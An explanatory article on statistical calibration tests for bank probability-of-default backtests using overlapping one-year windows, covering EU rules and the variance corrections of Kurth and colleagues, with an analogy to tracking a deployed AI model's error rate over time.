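# Rolling-window calibration tests with autocorrelated outcomes: from bank default-rate backtests to monitoring the error rates of deployed AI models

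## What a default-rate backtest checks, and how it resembles monitoring a model's errors

A calibration test compares a predicted rate with the rate that later occurred, to judge whether the gap between them is bigger than chance would explain. Banks usually call it a backtest and use it to check their estimates of how often borrowers will fail to repay. The operator of a deployed AI model has much the same problem. Suppose tests before release suggested that the model would get 5% of its answers wrong, and some months later reviewers check a few hundred answers and find 6% wrong. The model may be as accurate as before, with the extra errors due to chance, or something may have changed.

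Loan defaults and model errors both form a stream of yes/no outcomes. People tend to summarise such a stream with a rolling window, a fixed length of time (a year for banks, maybe a month for an AI service) that moves forward in steps shorter than itself. Successive windows then share much of their data, so the textbook formula for the uncertainty of an average no longer applies. Banks face this problem because European rules expect them to look at one-year default rates every quarter. *A hypothesis test for the long-term calibration in rating systems* (Kurth, Nendel and Streicher, 2023) derives a test for the long-term average of these rates, assuming that different borrowers default independently of one another. A deployed model's errors may well come in runs, for example when a faulty update takes three weeks to find, so a test designed for loans may not carry over.

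### Grades, default rates and the two ways to be wrong

The probability of default (PD) is the estimated chance that a borrower defaults within one year. A bank with its own rating model sorts borrowers into rating grades and gives each grade one PD, perhaps 0.2% for a good grade and 10% for a poor one. A portfolio is a set of loans that the bank models together, such as its loans to small firms. The PDs help determine how much capital the bank must hold against losses. Supervisors care about them because a bank whose PDs are too low holds too little capital.

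The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes detailed banking rules, defines the observed default rate in its *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017). On a reference date, the bank lists the borrowers who have any credit obligation to it and are not already in default. A year later, it calculates the share of them who defaulted at least once during that year. Borrowers who repay and leave before the year ends stay in the denominator.

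A test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the tester keeps unless the data make it implausible. Here the claim is that the PD is right, or at least not too low. The tester can wrongly reject a calibrated model (a false alarm, or type I error) or wrongly pass a miscalibrated one (a miss, or type II error). Testers usually fix the false-alarm rate in advance, most often at 5%, and accept the miss rate that results from that choice and the amount of data.

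Testers also have to decide whether to count deviations in both directions or only one. In *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data*, an EBA staff paper on 45 European banks, Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026) run a one-sided test. Their null hypothesis is that the model is "prudently calibrated", and only too many defaults count against it. That suits a supervisor, though they note that needlessly high PDs also hurt a bank's profits and its ability to lend. Kurth and colleagues run a two-sided test. Their null hypothesis is that the expected long-run rate equals the bank's estimate, and they reject it when the observed rate falls above or below an acceptance range. Checking both directions is also useful for an AI operator, because a sudden fall in recorded errors can mean that the grading has broken.

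### The one-period binomial test

Take one grade, one reference date and n borrowers. If the borrowers default independently, each with probability PD, the number of defaults follows a binomial distribution, and the default rate has mean PD and standard deviation √(PD(1−PD)/n). For reasonably large n a normal curve is close enough, and the one-sided test rejects the PD if

observed default rate ≥ PD + z·√(PD(1−PD)/n),

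where z is 1.645 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. Casellina and colleagues use the test in this form and take it from a working paper of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005).

With 200 borrowers and a PD of 5%, the bank expects 10 defaults, and the standard deviation of the default rate is 1.54 percentage points. The one-sided threshold is about 7.5%, or 15.07 defaults, so a grade with 15 defaults passes and one with 16 fails. Under the exact binomial distribution, the chance of 16 or more defaults is 4.4%. Rejecting at 15 would raise the chance of a false rejection to 7.8%, and no cut-off gives exactly 5% because defaults come in whole numbers. A two-sided test at the same level uses z = 1.96 and accepts 4 to 16 defaults, so a grade with 16 defaults would pass it.

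A pass is weak evidence for a grade this small. If the true default probability were 8%, the grade would still have 15 or fewer defaults about 46% of the time. A large grade, by contrast, can fail over a very small difference. Casellina and colleagues give the example of a PD of 0.83% and an observed default rate of 0.92%. The threshold is 1.50% with 500 borrowers and 1.10% with 3,000, so the grade passes at both sizes. With 50,000 borrowers the threshold drops to 0.90% and the grade fails, although the observed rate is only 0.09 percentage points above the PD. The same can happen to an AI service with a very large number of graded outputs, so its operator has to decide separately how large a difference is worth acting on.

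The Jeffreys test is a common variant. Given D defaults among n borrowers, it assigns the true default probability a beta distribution with parameters D + 0.5 and n − D + 0.5. The p-value is the share of that distribution below the PD. In the example above, 15 defaults give a p-value of about 6% and 16 give about 3%, so the conclusions are the same as with the binomial test. Casellina and colleagues cite the ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) for this test. When they repeated their simulations, they found identical results from the two methods.

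Both tests assume that defaults are independent. Tasche (2003), in *A traffic lights approach to PD validation*, considered the binomial test unreliable because a common shock such as a recession can push many firms into default together, and the test then rejects sound models more often than its stated 5%. Casellina and colleagues call this behaviour conservative, meaning that a badly calibrated model is less likely to pass. Statisticians normally use the word for nearly the opposite, a test whose false-alarm rate is no higher than the stated level. This causes confusion, because a test that rejects too many sound models can be conservative in the supervisor's sense but not in the statistician's.

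### What the European rules require

A probability of default (PD) is supposed to match an average over many years, so one bad year does not show that it is wrong. Article 180 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires banks that use their own models (the internal ratings-based, or IRB, approach) to estimate PDs from long-run averages of one-year default rates, and Article 185 requires them to validate those models regularly. The Basel Committee, whose members are central banks and supervisors from many countries, agrees the international framework behind these rules, but each jurisdiction writes its own law, and there is no single worldwide "Basel test" of default rates. Even *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* opens with a notice that its views are not the Committee's official ones.

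The EBA guidelines say in paragraph 78 that banks should evaluate their one-year default rates at least quarterly. Under paragraph 80, banks may base the long-run rate on either overlapping or non-overlapping one-year windows, provided they document an analysis of the biases each choice can introduce. Non-overlapping windows can miss short loans that begin and end between two reference dates, and the result can depend on whether the year starts in January or July. Overlapping windows give extra weight to periods that fall within several windows.

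Paragraph 81 makes the long-run default rate a plain average of the one-year rates, although banks may give recent years more weight for retail loans if recent data predict losses better. The plain average counts every window equally, regardless of how many borrowers it holds. For example, a year with 10 defaults among 100 borrowers and a year with 18 among 900 average to 6%, while the pooled rate is 2.8%. Kurth and colleagues stress this difference because intuition suggests the pooled rate, and the two rates have different variances.

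The history should cover at least the five most recent years, and under paragraph 82 a bank adds earlier years if it needs them to reflect the likely range of variation. Five years of data contain 17 one-year windows at quarterly steps, at most five of which do not overlap. Under paragraph 87, a bank should run quantitative calibration tests for each grade and each calibration segment (a part of the portfolio that the bank calibrates as a unit). The paragraph doesn't specify a test or a significance level. In May 2022 a bank asked the EBA whether a backtest should compare the long-run default rate with the average PD over the whole history or with the PDs current at the validation date. The EBA rejected the question in January 2023, saying it was unclear or did not identify a provision that needed explaining.

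The European Central Bank (ECB, 2026), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, explains in its guide to internal models how it interprets these rules. It prefers overlapping windows when the two methods give significantly different averages and at least one of two other conditions holds: the share of short-term and terminated contracts (or their default rates) is unstable over time, or the non-overlapping average varies significantly with the reference date chosen within the year. It also warns banks that a lack of statistical evidence that a PD differs from the long-run default rate is not enough to conclude that there is no material difference. For example, the test on the 200-borrower grade above has a 46% chance of missing a true default rate of 8%.

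Little of this has changed recently. The EBA lists its guidelines as in force, and their English text dates from November 2017. The ECB (2025) revised its guide in July 2025 to reflect amendments to the Capital Requirements Regulation and clarify its position on machine learning. It published the current version on 26 June 2026. According to its press release (2026), that version removes the material on credit conversion factors, which are estimates of how much of an unused credit line a borrower will have drawn by the time of default. In the same press release, the ECB describes such guides as non-binding. The EBA (2026) has suggested bringing the IRB rules together and harmonising the testing requirements for models with continuous and discrete rating scales, but only in a discussion paper, which does not change the rules.

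### Overlap correlation and serial dependence

Once a bank averages quarterly figures, its default rates are correlated with one another, and the correlation can have two quite different origins.

One-year windows that start on 1 January and 1 April of the same year share the nine months from April to December. A firm that is a customer on both dates and defaults in June counts as a default in both windows, so the two default rates tend to be high or low together, even if defaults are independent of one another. This overlap correlation comes entirely from counting the same borrowers more than once, and its size depends on how far the windows overlap and how many borrowers are in both. The bank knows the dates and can count those borrowers, so with an assumption about how defaults spread over the year, it can calculate the correlation instead of estimating it from a short history. Kurth and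 colleagues assume that a given borrower's default is equally likely to fall in any two intervals of the same length.

Serial dependence, or autocorrelation, is correlation over time in the outcomes themselves. For example, a two-year downturn raises the default rates of both years, even though the two calendar-year windows don't overlap. Casellina and colleagues describe default rates as highly persistent, and they find that earlier work on backtesting dealt mainly with the tendency of borrowers to default together at one time and paid little attention to persistence from year to year. A common shock within a single window makes borrowers default together, but it creates persistence only if it lasts into later windows.

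Non-overlapping windows remove the correlation caused by overlap but not serial dependence. Correcting for overlap in quarterly default rates likewise accounts only for the correlation that comes from double counting. An analyst who sees strong correlation between successive rates may make this correction and miss the remaining dependence. If bad years also tend to follow bad years, the long-run average is still less certain than the corrected formula implies. A plot of the quarterly rates does not show how much of their smoothness comes from overlap and how much from serial dependence.

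The same distinction applies to a deployed AI model. Its error rate is the share of its outputs in a window that are wrong by a fixed criterion, such as a reviewer's verdict or an answer that becomes known later. Drift is a change over time in the underlying probability of error, for instance because users start asking different questions or the developer replaces part of the system. An operator who recalculates a 30-day error rate every morning creates overlap correlation, since each window shares 29 of its 30 days with the previous one. Serial dependence appears if a broken search tool spoils answers for a week, and it would remain even if the operator calculated the rate only once a month, provided the fault ran across the month's end.

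## How overlapping windows change the variance of an average rate

Kurth and colleagues, whose test was published in *Risks* in 2024, calculate the overlap correlation by starting with one borrower on two reference dates and building up to the average of all the windows.

### One borrower in two overlapping years

The two dates are t and s, with s the later one, and w is the share of a year that their windows have in common. For 1 January and 1 April, w is 0.75. The borrower's default state x_t is 1 if the borrower defaults in the year after t and 0 if not, and x_s is defined the same way for the year after s. The states equal 1 with probabilities p_t and p_s. The covariance of the two states is the probability that both are 1, minus p_t·p_s, which would be the probability of both if the states were independent.

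Suppose the borrower defaults in the later window, which happens with probability p_s. Kurth and colleagues assume that the time of default is uniform within that year, so with probability w it falls in the shared months. The earlier window then contains the same default, and both states are 1. With probability 1 − w the default comes after the earlier window has closed. Both states are then 1 only if the borrower had also defaulted before, and the authors give that the ordinary probability p_t. Together,

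P(both are 1) = w·p_s + (1 − w)·p_s·p_t = p_t·p_s + w·p_s(1 − p_t),

and subtracting p_t·p_s leaves

Cov(x_t, x_s) = w·p_s(1 − p_t).

With a PD of 2% on both dates and w = 0.75, the chance of a default in both windows is 1.51%, against 0.04% if the states were independent. The covariance is the difference, 0.0147. Each state has variance 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, so the correlation is 0.75, which equals the overlap share w. The correlation is therefore 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 for windows that start one, two and three quarters apart, and zero for windows that start a year or more apart.

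The second default in this argument is unlikely to come from the same borrower, since a bank leaves a borrower in default off its next list, and few firms default, recover and default again within fifteen months. This does little harm, because the same formula holds for a place on the list if a new borrower with the same PD replaces the defaulter.

The uniform default time is a rougher assumption. If many firms fail in December, the windows starting in January and April share more than 75% of a typical year's defaults, and the windows starting in October and January share less. These shares average 75% over a full year of starting dates, so a seasonal pattern has little effect on a long average. The assumption is also slightly inconsistent when the borrower's PD changes between the two dates, because applying it to the earlier year gives w·p_t(1 − p_s), which differs from the result for the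 later year. Kurth and colleagues choose the later year because its information is more recent. Within a single grade the PD is the same at both dates, so the inconsistency disappears.

### From two default rates to the long-run average

A default rate is an average of default states, so the covariance of two default rates is an average of covariances between borrowers. Since different borrowers default independently by assumption, only the persisting cases, the borrowers who are on both lists, contribute to it. In a single grade with default probability p, n_t and n_s borrowers on the two dates and k borrowers on both,

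Cov(X_t, X_s) = w·k·p(1 − p)/(n_t·n_s),

where X_t and X_s are the two default rates. If the grade always has n borrowers, the correlation is w·k/n. A grade of 50 that keeps 45 of its borrowers from one quarter to the next has a correlation of 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 between successive default rates. Persistence is usually lower in a single grade than in the whole portfolio, since a borrower whose rating changes leaves the grade but stays with the bank.

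The variance of an average of N rates is the sum of their variances plus twice the sum of their covariances, all divided by N². With q reference dates per year, this gives

σ² = p(1 − p)/N² · (A + B),

A = Σ 1/n_t,

B = Σ 2·(q − i)/q · Σ k_{t,t+i}/(n_t·n_{t+i}).

A is the part of the variance a bank would get by treating the windows as independent, and B is the part added by overlap. In B, the outer sum runs over the lags i = 1 to q − 1 and the inner sum over all pairs of dates i steps apart, where k_{t,t+i} is the number of borrowers on the lists for both dates. A date with no borrowers in the grade does not count towards N, but it keeps its place in the calendar so that the lags stay correct.

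The outer sum stops at q − 1 because the formula omits serial dependence and therefore treats windows that start a year or more apart as uncorrelated.

### The test for a single grade

Under the null hypothesis every borrower in a single grade has the grade's PD, so the hypothesis supplies p, and the customer lists supply all the n and k. The tester has no variance left to estimate. (In a portfolio of several grades the null hypothesis gives only the average PD, and the variance also depends on how the individual PDs spread around it.) For a false-alarm rate α, the acceptance range is

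PD ± z · √( PD(1 − PD)/N² · (A + B) ),

where z is the 1 − α/2 quantile of the standard normal distribution, 1.96 for α = 5%.

Showing that the average is approximately normal takes a separate argument, because the default rates are correlated and the textbook central limit theorem assumes independent terms. Kurth and colleagues regroup the sum so that each term contains everything one borrower contributes to the average across all the windows. Terms for different borrowers are independent, so the Lindeberg–Feller version of the theorem, which allows terms to have different distributions, applies.

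Dates with very few borrowers can make the normal approximation much less accurate. Every window has the same weight, so one default on a date with two borrowers moves the average as much as 50 defaults on a date with 100. Kurth and colleagues simulated a grade with a PD of 1% and 56 reference dates, eight of which had between one and five borrowers while the rest had 100. The simulated distribution differed a lot from the normal one in the tails, which determine whether the test rejects. When the small dates had ten borrowers each, the difference almost vanished. They suggest using the test when there are at least 30 reference dates, at least two borrowers on each, and at least a tenth as many borrowers on the smallest date as on the largest. However, they ran these simulations with annual windows that don't overlap, and 30 overlapping windows started quarterly contain much less information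 than 30 annual ones.

### An example with 32 quarterly dates

Kurth and colleagues work through a grade with a PD of 2%, 50 borrowers on every date and 32 quarterly reference dates. In their main case 45 of the 50 borrowers are still in the grade after one quarter, 40 after two and 35 after three. Here A is 32/50 = 0.64. The three lags contribute

- 1.5 × 31 × 45/2,500 = 0.837
- 1.0 × 30 × 40/2,500 = 0.480
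- 0.5 × 29 × 35/2,500 = 0.203

to B, which makes 1.52. The variance is 0.0196 × 2.16/32² = 4.13×10⁻⁵, and the standard deviation of the long-run rate is 0.64 percentage points.

For comparison, they take two extreme cases. In the first, all the borrowers stay throughout. In the second, no borrower on one quarter's list is on the next, so overlap has no effect. They call the second case purely hypothetical, since customers would have to change grade constantly, but its variance is the same as the one a tester would calculate by ignoring overlap. The acceptance ranges and false-alarm rates below follow from their variances.

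| Borrowers remaining after one, two and three quarters | Variance of the long-run rate | Acceptance range at 5% | False-alarm rate if the tester ignores overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.23×10⁻⁵ | 1.31% to 2.69% | 5% |
| 90%, 80%, 70% | 4.13×10⁻⁵ | 0.74% to 3.26% | 29% |
| All | 4.71×10⁻⁵ | 0.66% to 3.34% | 32% |

The 29% comes from using too small a standard deviation. A tester who ignores overlap takes the standard deviation to be 0.35 percentage points, and rejects when the long-run rate is more than 1.96 × 0.35 = 0.69 points away from 2%. The real standard deviation in the middle case is 0.64 points, so the rejection threshold is only 1.07 standard deviations from 2%. A normal variable lands further out than that 29% of the time. A bank with ten well-calibrated grades like this one could expect about three of them to fail.

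The normal approximation is reasonably accurate here, considering how few defaults are involved. If all borrowers persist and the bank replaces those who default, then on average the 32 windows contain 32 recorded defaults, which come from fewer than nine separate events, most of them counted four times. If the number of events in each quarter follows a Poisson distribution, the corrected test rejects a calibrated grade close to 5% of the time. The rate is above the range roughly 3.5% of the time and below it roughly 1.4% of the time.

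Loois, in *Backtesting Solvency II value-at-risk models using a rolling horizon*, describes the same kind of mistake in a review of Dutch pension fund rules. The review concluded that the rules assumed too mild a severe fall in share prices, because history contained too many worse falls. Loois found that the rolling window could explain the number of worse falls. For realistic parameter values, it can make the probability of finding an extreme event seven times as high.

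### Why four times as many windows add so little

If all borrowers persist and their number is constant, the formula simplifies. The correlation between windows i steps apart is (q − i)/q, and adding these up shows that overlap multiplies the variance by

q − (q² − 1)/(3N).

The factor is 3.84 for 32 quarterly dates, and as the history gets longer it approaches q, which is 4 for quarterly windows and 12 for monthly ones. Moving from annual to quarterly windows gives four times as many rates to average, which would divide the variance by four, but overlap multiplies it by almost four. The result is very close to the variance for N/q separate years. Eight separate years with 50 borrowers give 0.0196/(50 × 8) = 4.9×10⁻⁵, only 4% more than the 4.71×10⁻⁵ for 32 overlapping windows.

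Even that 4% comes from a longer history. The 32 windows cover eight and three-quarter years, because the last starts seven and three-quarter years after the first and runs for a year. Exactly eight years of data hold 29 quarterly windows, and their average has a variance of 5.17×10⁻⁵, slightly higher than for eight separate years.

The overlapping average is worse because it gives less weight to the two ends of the history. A default in the first quarter falls in one window, a default in the second quarter falls in two, and a default falls in four windows only from the fourth quarter on. The same happens in reverse at the end. Wosnitza (2026) derives this result differently in *Quantification of Margin of Conservatism Category C*, a paper about the safety margin that banks add to their PDs for estimation error. The paper rewrites the average of overlapping one-year rates as a weighted sum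 of monthly default counts. The first and last 11 months have reduced weights, and every month in between has the same full weight.

To simplify, Wosnitza keeps the number of borrowers constant and counts defaults of borrowers who joined after the window began, although the EBA's definition excludes them. If defaults are independent, the formula's terms for correlation between the monthly counts are zero, and the variance contains the factor 1 − 143/(36T), where T is the number of monthly windows. Putting q = 12 and N = T into the earlier factor gives 12 − 143/(3T), which is 12 times this one, so the two derivations agree exactly.

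The reduced weights make a recent change harder to notice. With quarterly windows, the latest quarter counts a quarter as much in the average as one in the middle of the history, and with monthly windows the latest month counts a twelfth as much. More frequent windows also make the uncorrected test worse. With a long history and full persistence, a nominal 5% test that ignores overlap rejects a calibrated grade about 33% of the time with quarterly windows and 57% with monthly ones. The extra windows add data points, so the test uses a narrower range around the PD, although the number of separate defaults has hardly changed.

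### What overlapping windows are good for

Overlapping windows let a bank see some of the short loans that separate one-year windows miss. For example, the list of 1 April includes a borrower who takes a six-month loan in February and defaults in June. Such defaults are real additions, unlike the defaults that are counted in more than one window. A quarterly list still misses a loan that starts in February and defaults in March. According to Kurth and colleagues, most institutions whose portfolios have few observed defaults prefer overlapping windows because they capture these additional defaults.

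The average also depends less on the starting date the bank chooses. The 32 quarterly windows form four series of eight non-overlapping years, starting in January, April, July and October. With 50 persisting borrowers, moving from the January series to the July series drops the first six months of the history and adds six months at the end. Each default in either half-year shifts the average by 0.25 percentage points, which is a lot for a PD of 2%. Averaging all four series reduces this effect and makes it harder to pick a convenient starting month.

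Actuaries have the same trouble with annual investment returns. EU rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of possible outcomes over one year, but most markets have only a few decades of relevant data. *Calibration of VaR models with overlapping data* (Frankland and colleagues, 2019) compares estimates from separate years with estimates from annual windows that overlap by 11 months, using 1,000 simulations of monthly returns for histories of up to 50 years. The two methods had similar errors when estimating the mean return. Overlapping windows gave better estimates of the variance of annual returns, and according to earlier theoretical work reviewed in the paper, they reduce the standard error of that estimate by about a third. The bank's test is about a mean, so this improvement doesn't apply to it.

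Frankland and colleagues also measured how overlap affects the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether data fit a given distribution by finding the largest gap between the two. When they applied a nominal 5% test to overlapping data from a distribution that did fit, it rejected the distribution 44% of the time. To correct this, they simulated many data sets with the same overlap from the fitted distribution, recorded the largest gap in each, and rejected only if the gap in the real data exceeded 95% of those gaps. This lowered the rejection rate to 5.3%.

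A bank could simulate defaults for a single grade using only the PD under test and the customer lists. Kurth and colleagues prefer a formula, which others can easily reproduce. They rule out simulation for a whole portfolio because it would require the true PD of every borrower, and the bank has only the estimates from the model it is testing.

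## The conservative calibration test when the variance is unknown

In a single grade every borrower has the same PD, so the null hypothesis determines both the mean and the variance. A whole portfolio mixes very safe borrowers with others close to default. To test it, Kurth and colleagues compare the long-run default rate with the "long-run central tendency", which is the average PD that the bank's model gives the borrowers on each date, averaged over all dates. The null hypothesis is that the expected long-run rate equals this number, say 1%. Every borrower could have a PD of 1%, or most could be much safer and a few much riskier, so this hypothesis does not determine the variance.

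### Why the average PD leaves the variance open

The number of defaults becomes more predictable as the risk is concentrated in fewer borrowers. Suppose a bank has 1,000 borrowers with an average PD of 1%. If each has a PD of 1%, the number of defaults in a year has a mean of 10 and a variance of 9.9. If ten borrowers are certain to default and the other 990 are certain not to, the mean is still 10 but the variance is zero.

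*The Poisson binomial distribution* (2019), a survey of sums of independent yes/no outcomes with unequal probabilities, gives the general formula. For n borrowers with default probabilities p_1 to p_n and average p̄, the number of defaults has variance

n·p̄(1 − p̄) − Σ(p_i − p̄)².

The first term is the ordinary binomial variance, and the second subtracts the spread of the PDs around their average, so the variance is largest when all the PDs are equal. The survey credits Wassily Hoeffding with a stronger result, that the binomial is the most spread out of all such distributions with a given mean.

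When the average PD is low, the variance of an ordinary portfolio is close to this maximum. For example, 40% of the borrowers might have a PD of 0.1%, 30% a PD of 0.5%, 20% a PD of 1.5% and 10% a PD of 5.1%. The average PD is then 1%, and with 1,000 borrowers the variance is 9.69, only 2% less than with equal PDs.

Kurth and colleagues use σ²_min in the test, the smallest variance that any set of PDs with the right average could produce. They do not calculate the variance from the PDs in the bank's own model because that would require assumptions far beyond the null hypothesis.

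### Finding the variance floor

The search treats each borrower's PD on each date as an unknown number between PD_min and PD_max, the PDs of the best and worst grades on the bank's scale. The only other condition is that their average over the whole history equals the long-run central tendency μ.

The variance of the long-run rate contains a term p(1 − p) for each borrower in each window. It also contains a covariance for each borrower present in two overlapping windows, proportional to p_s(1 − p_t), where s is the later date. This product of two unknowns makes the exact problem hard to solve, especially when there are tens of thousands of them, so Kurth and colleagues simplify it.

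They begin by replacing p_t with p_s, assuming that a borrower's PD stays the same on average over a year. They consider this cautious for most portfolios. If the same set of PDs occurs on both dates, the sum of the products is smallest when each borrower keeps its PD. For two borrowers with PDs of 1% and 5%, the sum is 0.0574 if they keep their PDs and 0.0590 if they swap.

Every term now has the form x(1 − x), multiplied by a known weight. This curve bulges upwards, so a straight line joining two of its points lies below it in between. Kurth and colleagues use the line through PD_min and PD_max,

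f(x) = (1 − PD_min − PD_max)·x + PD_min·PD_max.

With a PD_min of 0.03% and a PD_max of 20%, the height at x = 1% is 0.0099 for the curve and 0.008057 for the line.

The result is a linear programme, meaning the minimisation of a weighted sum under linear conditions. Such problems usually need a special algorithm, but here sorting is enough. Each combination of a borrower and a date has one weight in the average PD and another in the variance. The tester

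1. divides the variance weight by the average weight for every combination, and sorts the ratios from largest to smallest
2. sets every PD to PD_max
3. goes down the list, lowering each PD to PD_min, until the average has fallen to μ
4. gives the last PD whatever value makes the average exact.

No other arrangement gives a lower variance, because moving default risk from a combination with a low ratio to one with a high ratio would increase it. All the PDs except possibly one end up at PD_min or PD_max, where the line and the curve meet. Using the straight line therefore loses almost no accuracy, and nearly all of the gap between the floor and a real portfolio's variance comes from placing the PDs at these extremes.

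The acceptance range is μ ± z·σ_min, with z = 1.96 for a nominal 5% test.

This derivation comes from the December 2023 preprint. The abstract of the 2024 journal version no longer mentions "several methods for a conservative calibration test", although Kurth and colleagues still write there that they solve the problem of the unknown distribution of default probabilities. A Bielefeld University working paper dated August 2025 has the preprint's abstract and its file is labelled "First Version, 2023", so it isn't a later revision. In the journal version, two of the three authors give a bank, Landesbank Baden-Württemberg, as their affiliation.

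### More false alarms and fewer misses

A variance that is too small makes the acceptance range too narrow. Kurth and colleagues note that using the floor therefore makes the test fail more calibrated portfolios (type I errors) and pass fewer miscalibrated ones (type II errors). Their test is conservative in the supervisory sense, because it errs towards rejection, but not in the statistical sense, because its false-alarm rate can exceed the stated 5%.

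The notation in the preprint makes this easy to miss. Kurth and colleagues choose the limits of the range so that the probability of rejection is at most α, but they state this for a substitute variable whose variance is σ²_min. The real long-run rate usually has a larger variance, so it falls outside the range more often. They also compare the effect to "lowering the significance level", which is confusing because α in their formulas is the false-alarm rate, and the effect is like raising it.

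How much this matters depends on the rating scale. In one of their examples, the portfolio has 1,000 borrowers on each of 60 quarterly dates, with PDs between 0.03% and 20% and an average of 1%. If all the borrowers stay in the portfolio and the average PD is the same on every date, the floor is 0.008057/0.0099, or 81%, of the variance with equal PDs, so the standard deviation is 90% as large. If every borrower really has a PD of 1%, the nominal 5% test then rejects at 1.77 true standard deviations instead of 1.96, which happens 7.7% of the time. For the four-grade mix above, the rejection rate is 7.4%.

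The table compares this range with two others for the same portfolio. The last row uses the linear programme as Kurth and colleagues define it, without requiring the average PD to be the same on every date.

| Variance used in the test | Share of the equal-PD variance | Acceptance range | False alarms if every PD is 1% | Misses if every PD is 1.15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal PDs | 100% | 0.84% to 1.16% | 5% | 53% |
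| Floor with a steady average PD | 81% | 0.86% to 1.14% | 7.7% | 46% |
| Floor from the unrestricted programme | 49% | 0.89% to 1.11% | 17% | 32% |

A supervisor may accept the second row, since the false-alarm rate rises by less than three percentage points and the miss rate falls by seven. But a tester could get much the same trade-off by using the equal-PD variance and openly choosing α = 7.7%.

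A tester who wants to keep the false-alarm rate within 5% should use the largest variance instead of the smallest. If the average PD is steady and the persisting borrowers are as risky as the rest, the largest variance is the equal-PD variance, and the calculation is the same as for a single grade with PD μ. With the four-grade mix, this test gives false alarms 4.8% of the time, so not knowing the mix makes little difference. At low PDs, the reason to use the floor is therefore more a preference for strictness than a difficulty in estimating the variance.

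### Why the unrestricted floor is so low

The condition on the average PD applies to the whole history, so the programme can move default risk between dates as well as between borrowers. The dates have unequal weights in the variance, because each overlap covariance depends on the PD at the later of its two dates. A PD on the first date therefore has no overlap terms. If all the borrowers persist, the weights of the first four quarterly dates are in the ratio 1 : 2.5 : 3.5 : 4, and every later date has the same weight as the fourth.

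The variance is therefore smallest when the high PDs fall on the earliest dates. In the example with 60 dates, the solution gives a PD of 20% to every borrower on the first two dates and to 91% of borrowers on the third. Every borrower has a PD of 0.03% on the remaining 57 dates. The average PD over the history is still 1%, but the variance is 49% of the equal-PD variance.

No portfolio could behave like this under the test's assumptions. Suppose the third date is 1 July. A borrower who has a PD of 20% for the following year, and is equally likely to default at any time in that year, has a 15% chance of defaulting from October through June. Yet the solution gives the same borrower a PD of 0.03% for the year that starts on 1 October. The solution also contradicts the assumption that PDs stay constant on average over a year, which Kurth and colleagues needed to make the problem linear.

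Turnover makes matters worse. Suppose the bank replaces 50 long-standing borrowers with new ones every quarter. A newcomer was in no earlier window, so its first PD also has no overlap terms. The solution can give newcomers a PD of 20% for one quarter and 0.03% afterwards, so that hardly any of the risk is counted twice. The floor falls to 24% of the equal-PD variance, and the nominal 5% test has about a 33% chance of rejecting a portfolio in which every borrower has a PD of 1%. A test that ignored overlap would reject it 31% of the time, so in this case the minimisation undoes Kurth and colleagues' correction for overlap.

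The remedy is to require that the average PD is the same on every date and that persisting borrowers are on average as risky as the others. The tester then needs no sorting, because the floor is

σ²_min = f(μ)·(A + B)/N²,

where A and B are the same sums over the customer lists as in the test for a single grade. This gives the 81% in the table, with or without turnover. The two requirements go beyond the null hypothesis, and a bank whose average PD moved a lot during the history would have to replace the first with something looser, such as the model's own average for each date. That seems a smaller concession than allowing for a portfolio that cannot exist.

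### Ruling out other unlikely portfolios

Even with a steady average, the portfolio with the smallest variance in the example looks odd, with 4.9% of borrowers in the worst grade, 95.1% in the best and none in between. Kurth and colleagues call this U-shaped distribution highly unusual, both for a portfolio with many rated customers and for one with hardly any customers in the worst grade.

The PD of the worst grade strongly affects the floor, however few borrowers are in that grade. With an average PD of 1% and a PD_max of 10%, the floor is 91% of the equal-PD variance and the false-alarm rate is at most 6.1%. With a PD_max of 30% the figures are 72% and 9.7%, and with 45% they are 57% and 14%. A bank could make its test stricter by adding a very bad grade to its scale and leaving it almost empty. The floor is close to zero if some cases are nearly certain to fail, as can happen with questions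 put to an AI model.

Kurth and colleagues suggest two restrictions that raise the floor. In one, the tester assumes that the borrowers in the worst few grades are spread evenly across them. The easy way to do this is to replace PD_max with the average PD of those grades. If the three worst grades have PDs of 5%, 10% and 20%, the average is 11.7%, the floor rises from 81% to 90% of the equal-PD variance, and the false-alarm rate falls to 6.4%.

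This shortcut no longer gives a lower bound on the variance, because it leaves out the spread of PDs within the three grades. A portfolio with 8.3% of its borrowers spread evenly over those grades and the rest at 0.03% also has an average PD of 1%, but its variance is 86% of the equal-PD variance. This small difference makes the test slightly less strict. Kurth and colleagues still consider the method conservative enough.

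The other restriction requires each grade to hold at least a fraction δ of the borrowers that the model puts there, which means partly trusting the model's distribution of borrowers. For a stable portfolio, this moves the floor a fraction δ of the way towards the variance implied by the model. With δ = ½ and the four-grade mix above, the floor is 90% of the equal-PD variance. The tester has to justify δ, since neither the null hypothesis nor the default data determine it.

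Kurth and colleagues also tried a harsher version of the test, which they advise against. It replaces 1 − p with 1 − PD_max for every borrower, which amounts to assuming that all persisting borrowers had previously been in the worst grade. In the example with 60 dates, the acceptance range was 0.994 times as wide as before. With an average PD of 0.06% and a PD_max of 45%, it was only 0.778 times as wide. Almost all the borrowers in the second case have a PD of 0.03%, and for them the method replaces a factor of 0.9997 with 0.55.

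These two ratios also confirm that the paper's own example includes the implausible first dates. The unrestricted programme with persisting borrowers reproduces both 0.994 and 0.778, whereas a steady average PD would give 0.996 and 0.843.

### A formula without the linear programme

In an appendix, Kurth and colleagues derive a lower bound on the variance that needs no minimisation:

σ²_alt = (C + K₁)·μ/N − K₂/N².

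C accounts for the variance within single windows, and K₁ accounts for the overlap between windows. K₂ corrects for the first few dates, which have fewer earlier windows to overlap with. All three include the factor 1 − PD_max, either directly or through the terms they are built from, so this part of the calculation treats every borrower as if they were in the worst grade.

The formula also applies the largest number of borrowers on any date, and the smallest number who persist, to the whole history. If a portfolio grows steadily from 500 to 1,000 borrowers, C uses 1,000 for every date, which understates the variance within single windows by 28%. Kurth and colleagues warn that the risk of a false alarm may be disproportionately large for growing or shrinking portfolios and for those made up mainly of very safe borrowers. They consider the linear programme much less conservative and suitable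 for far more portfolios.

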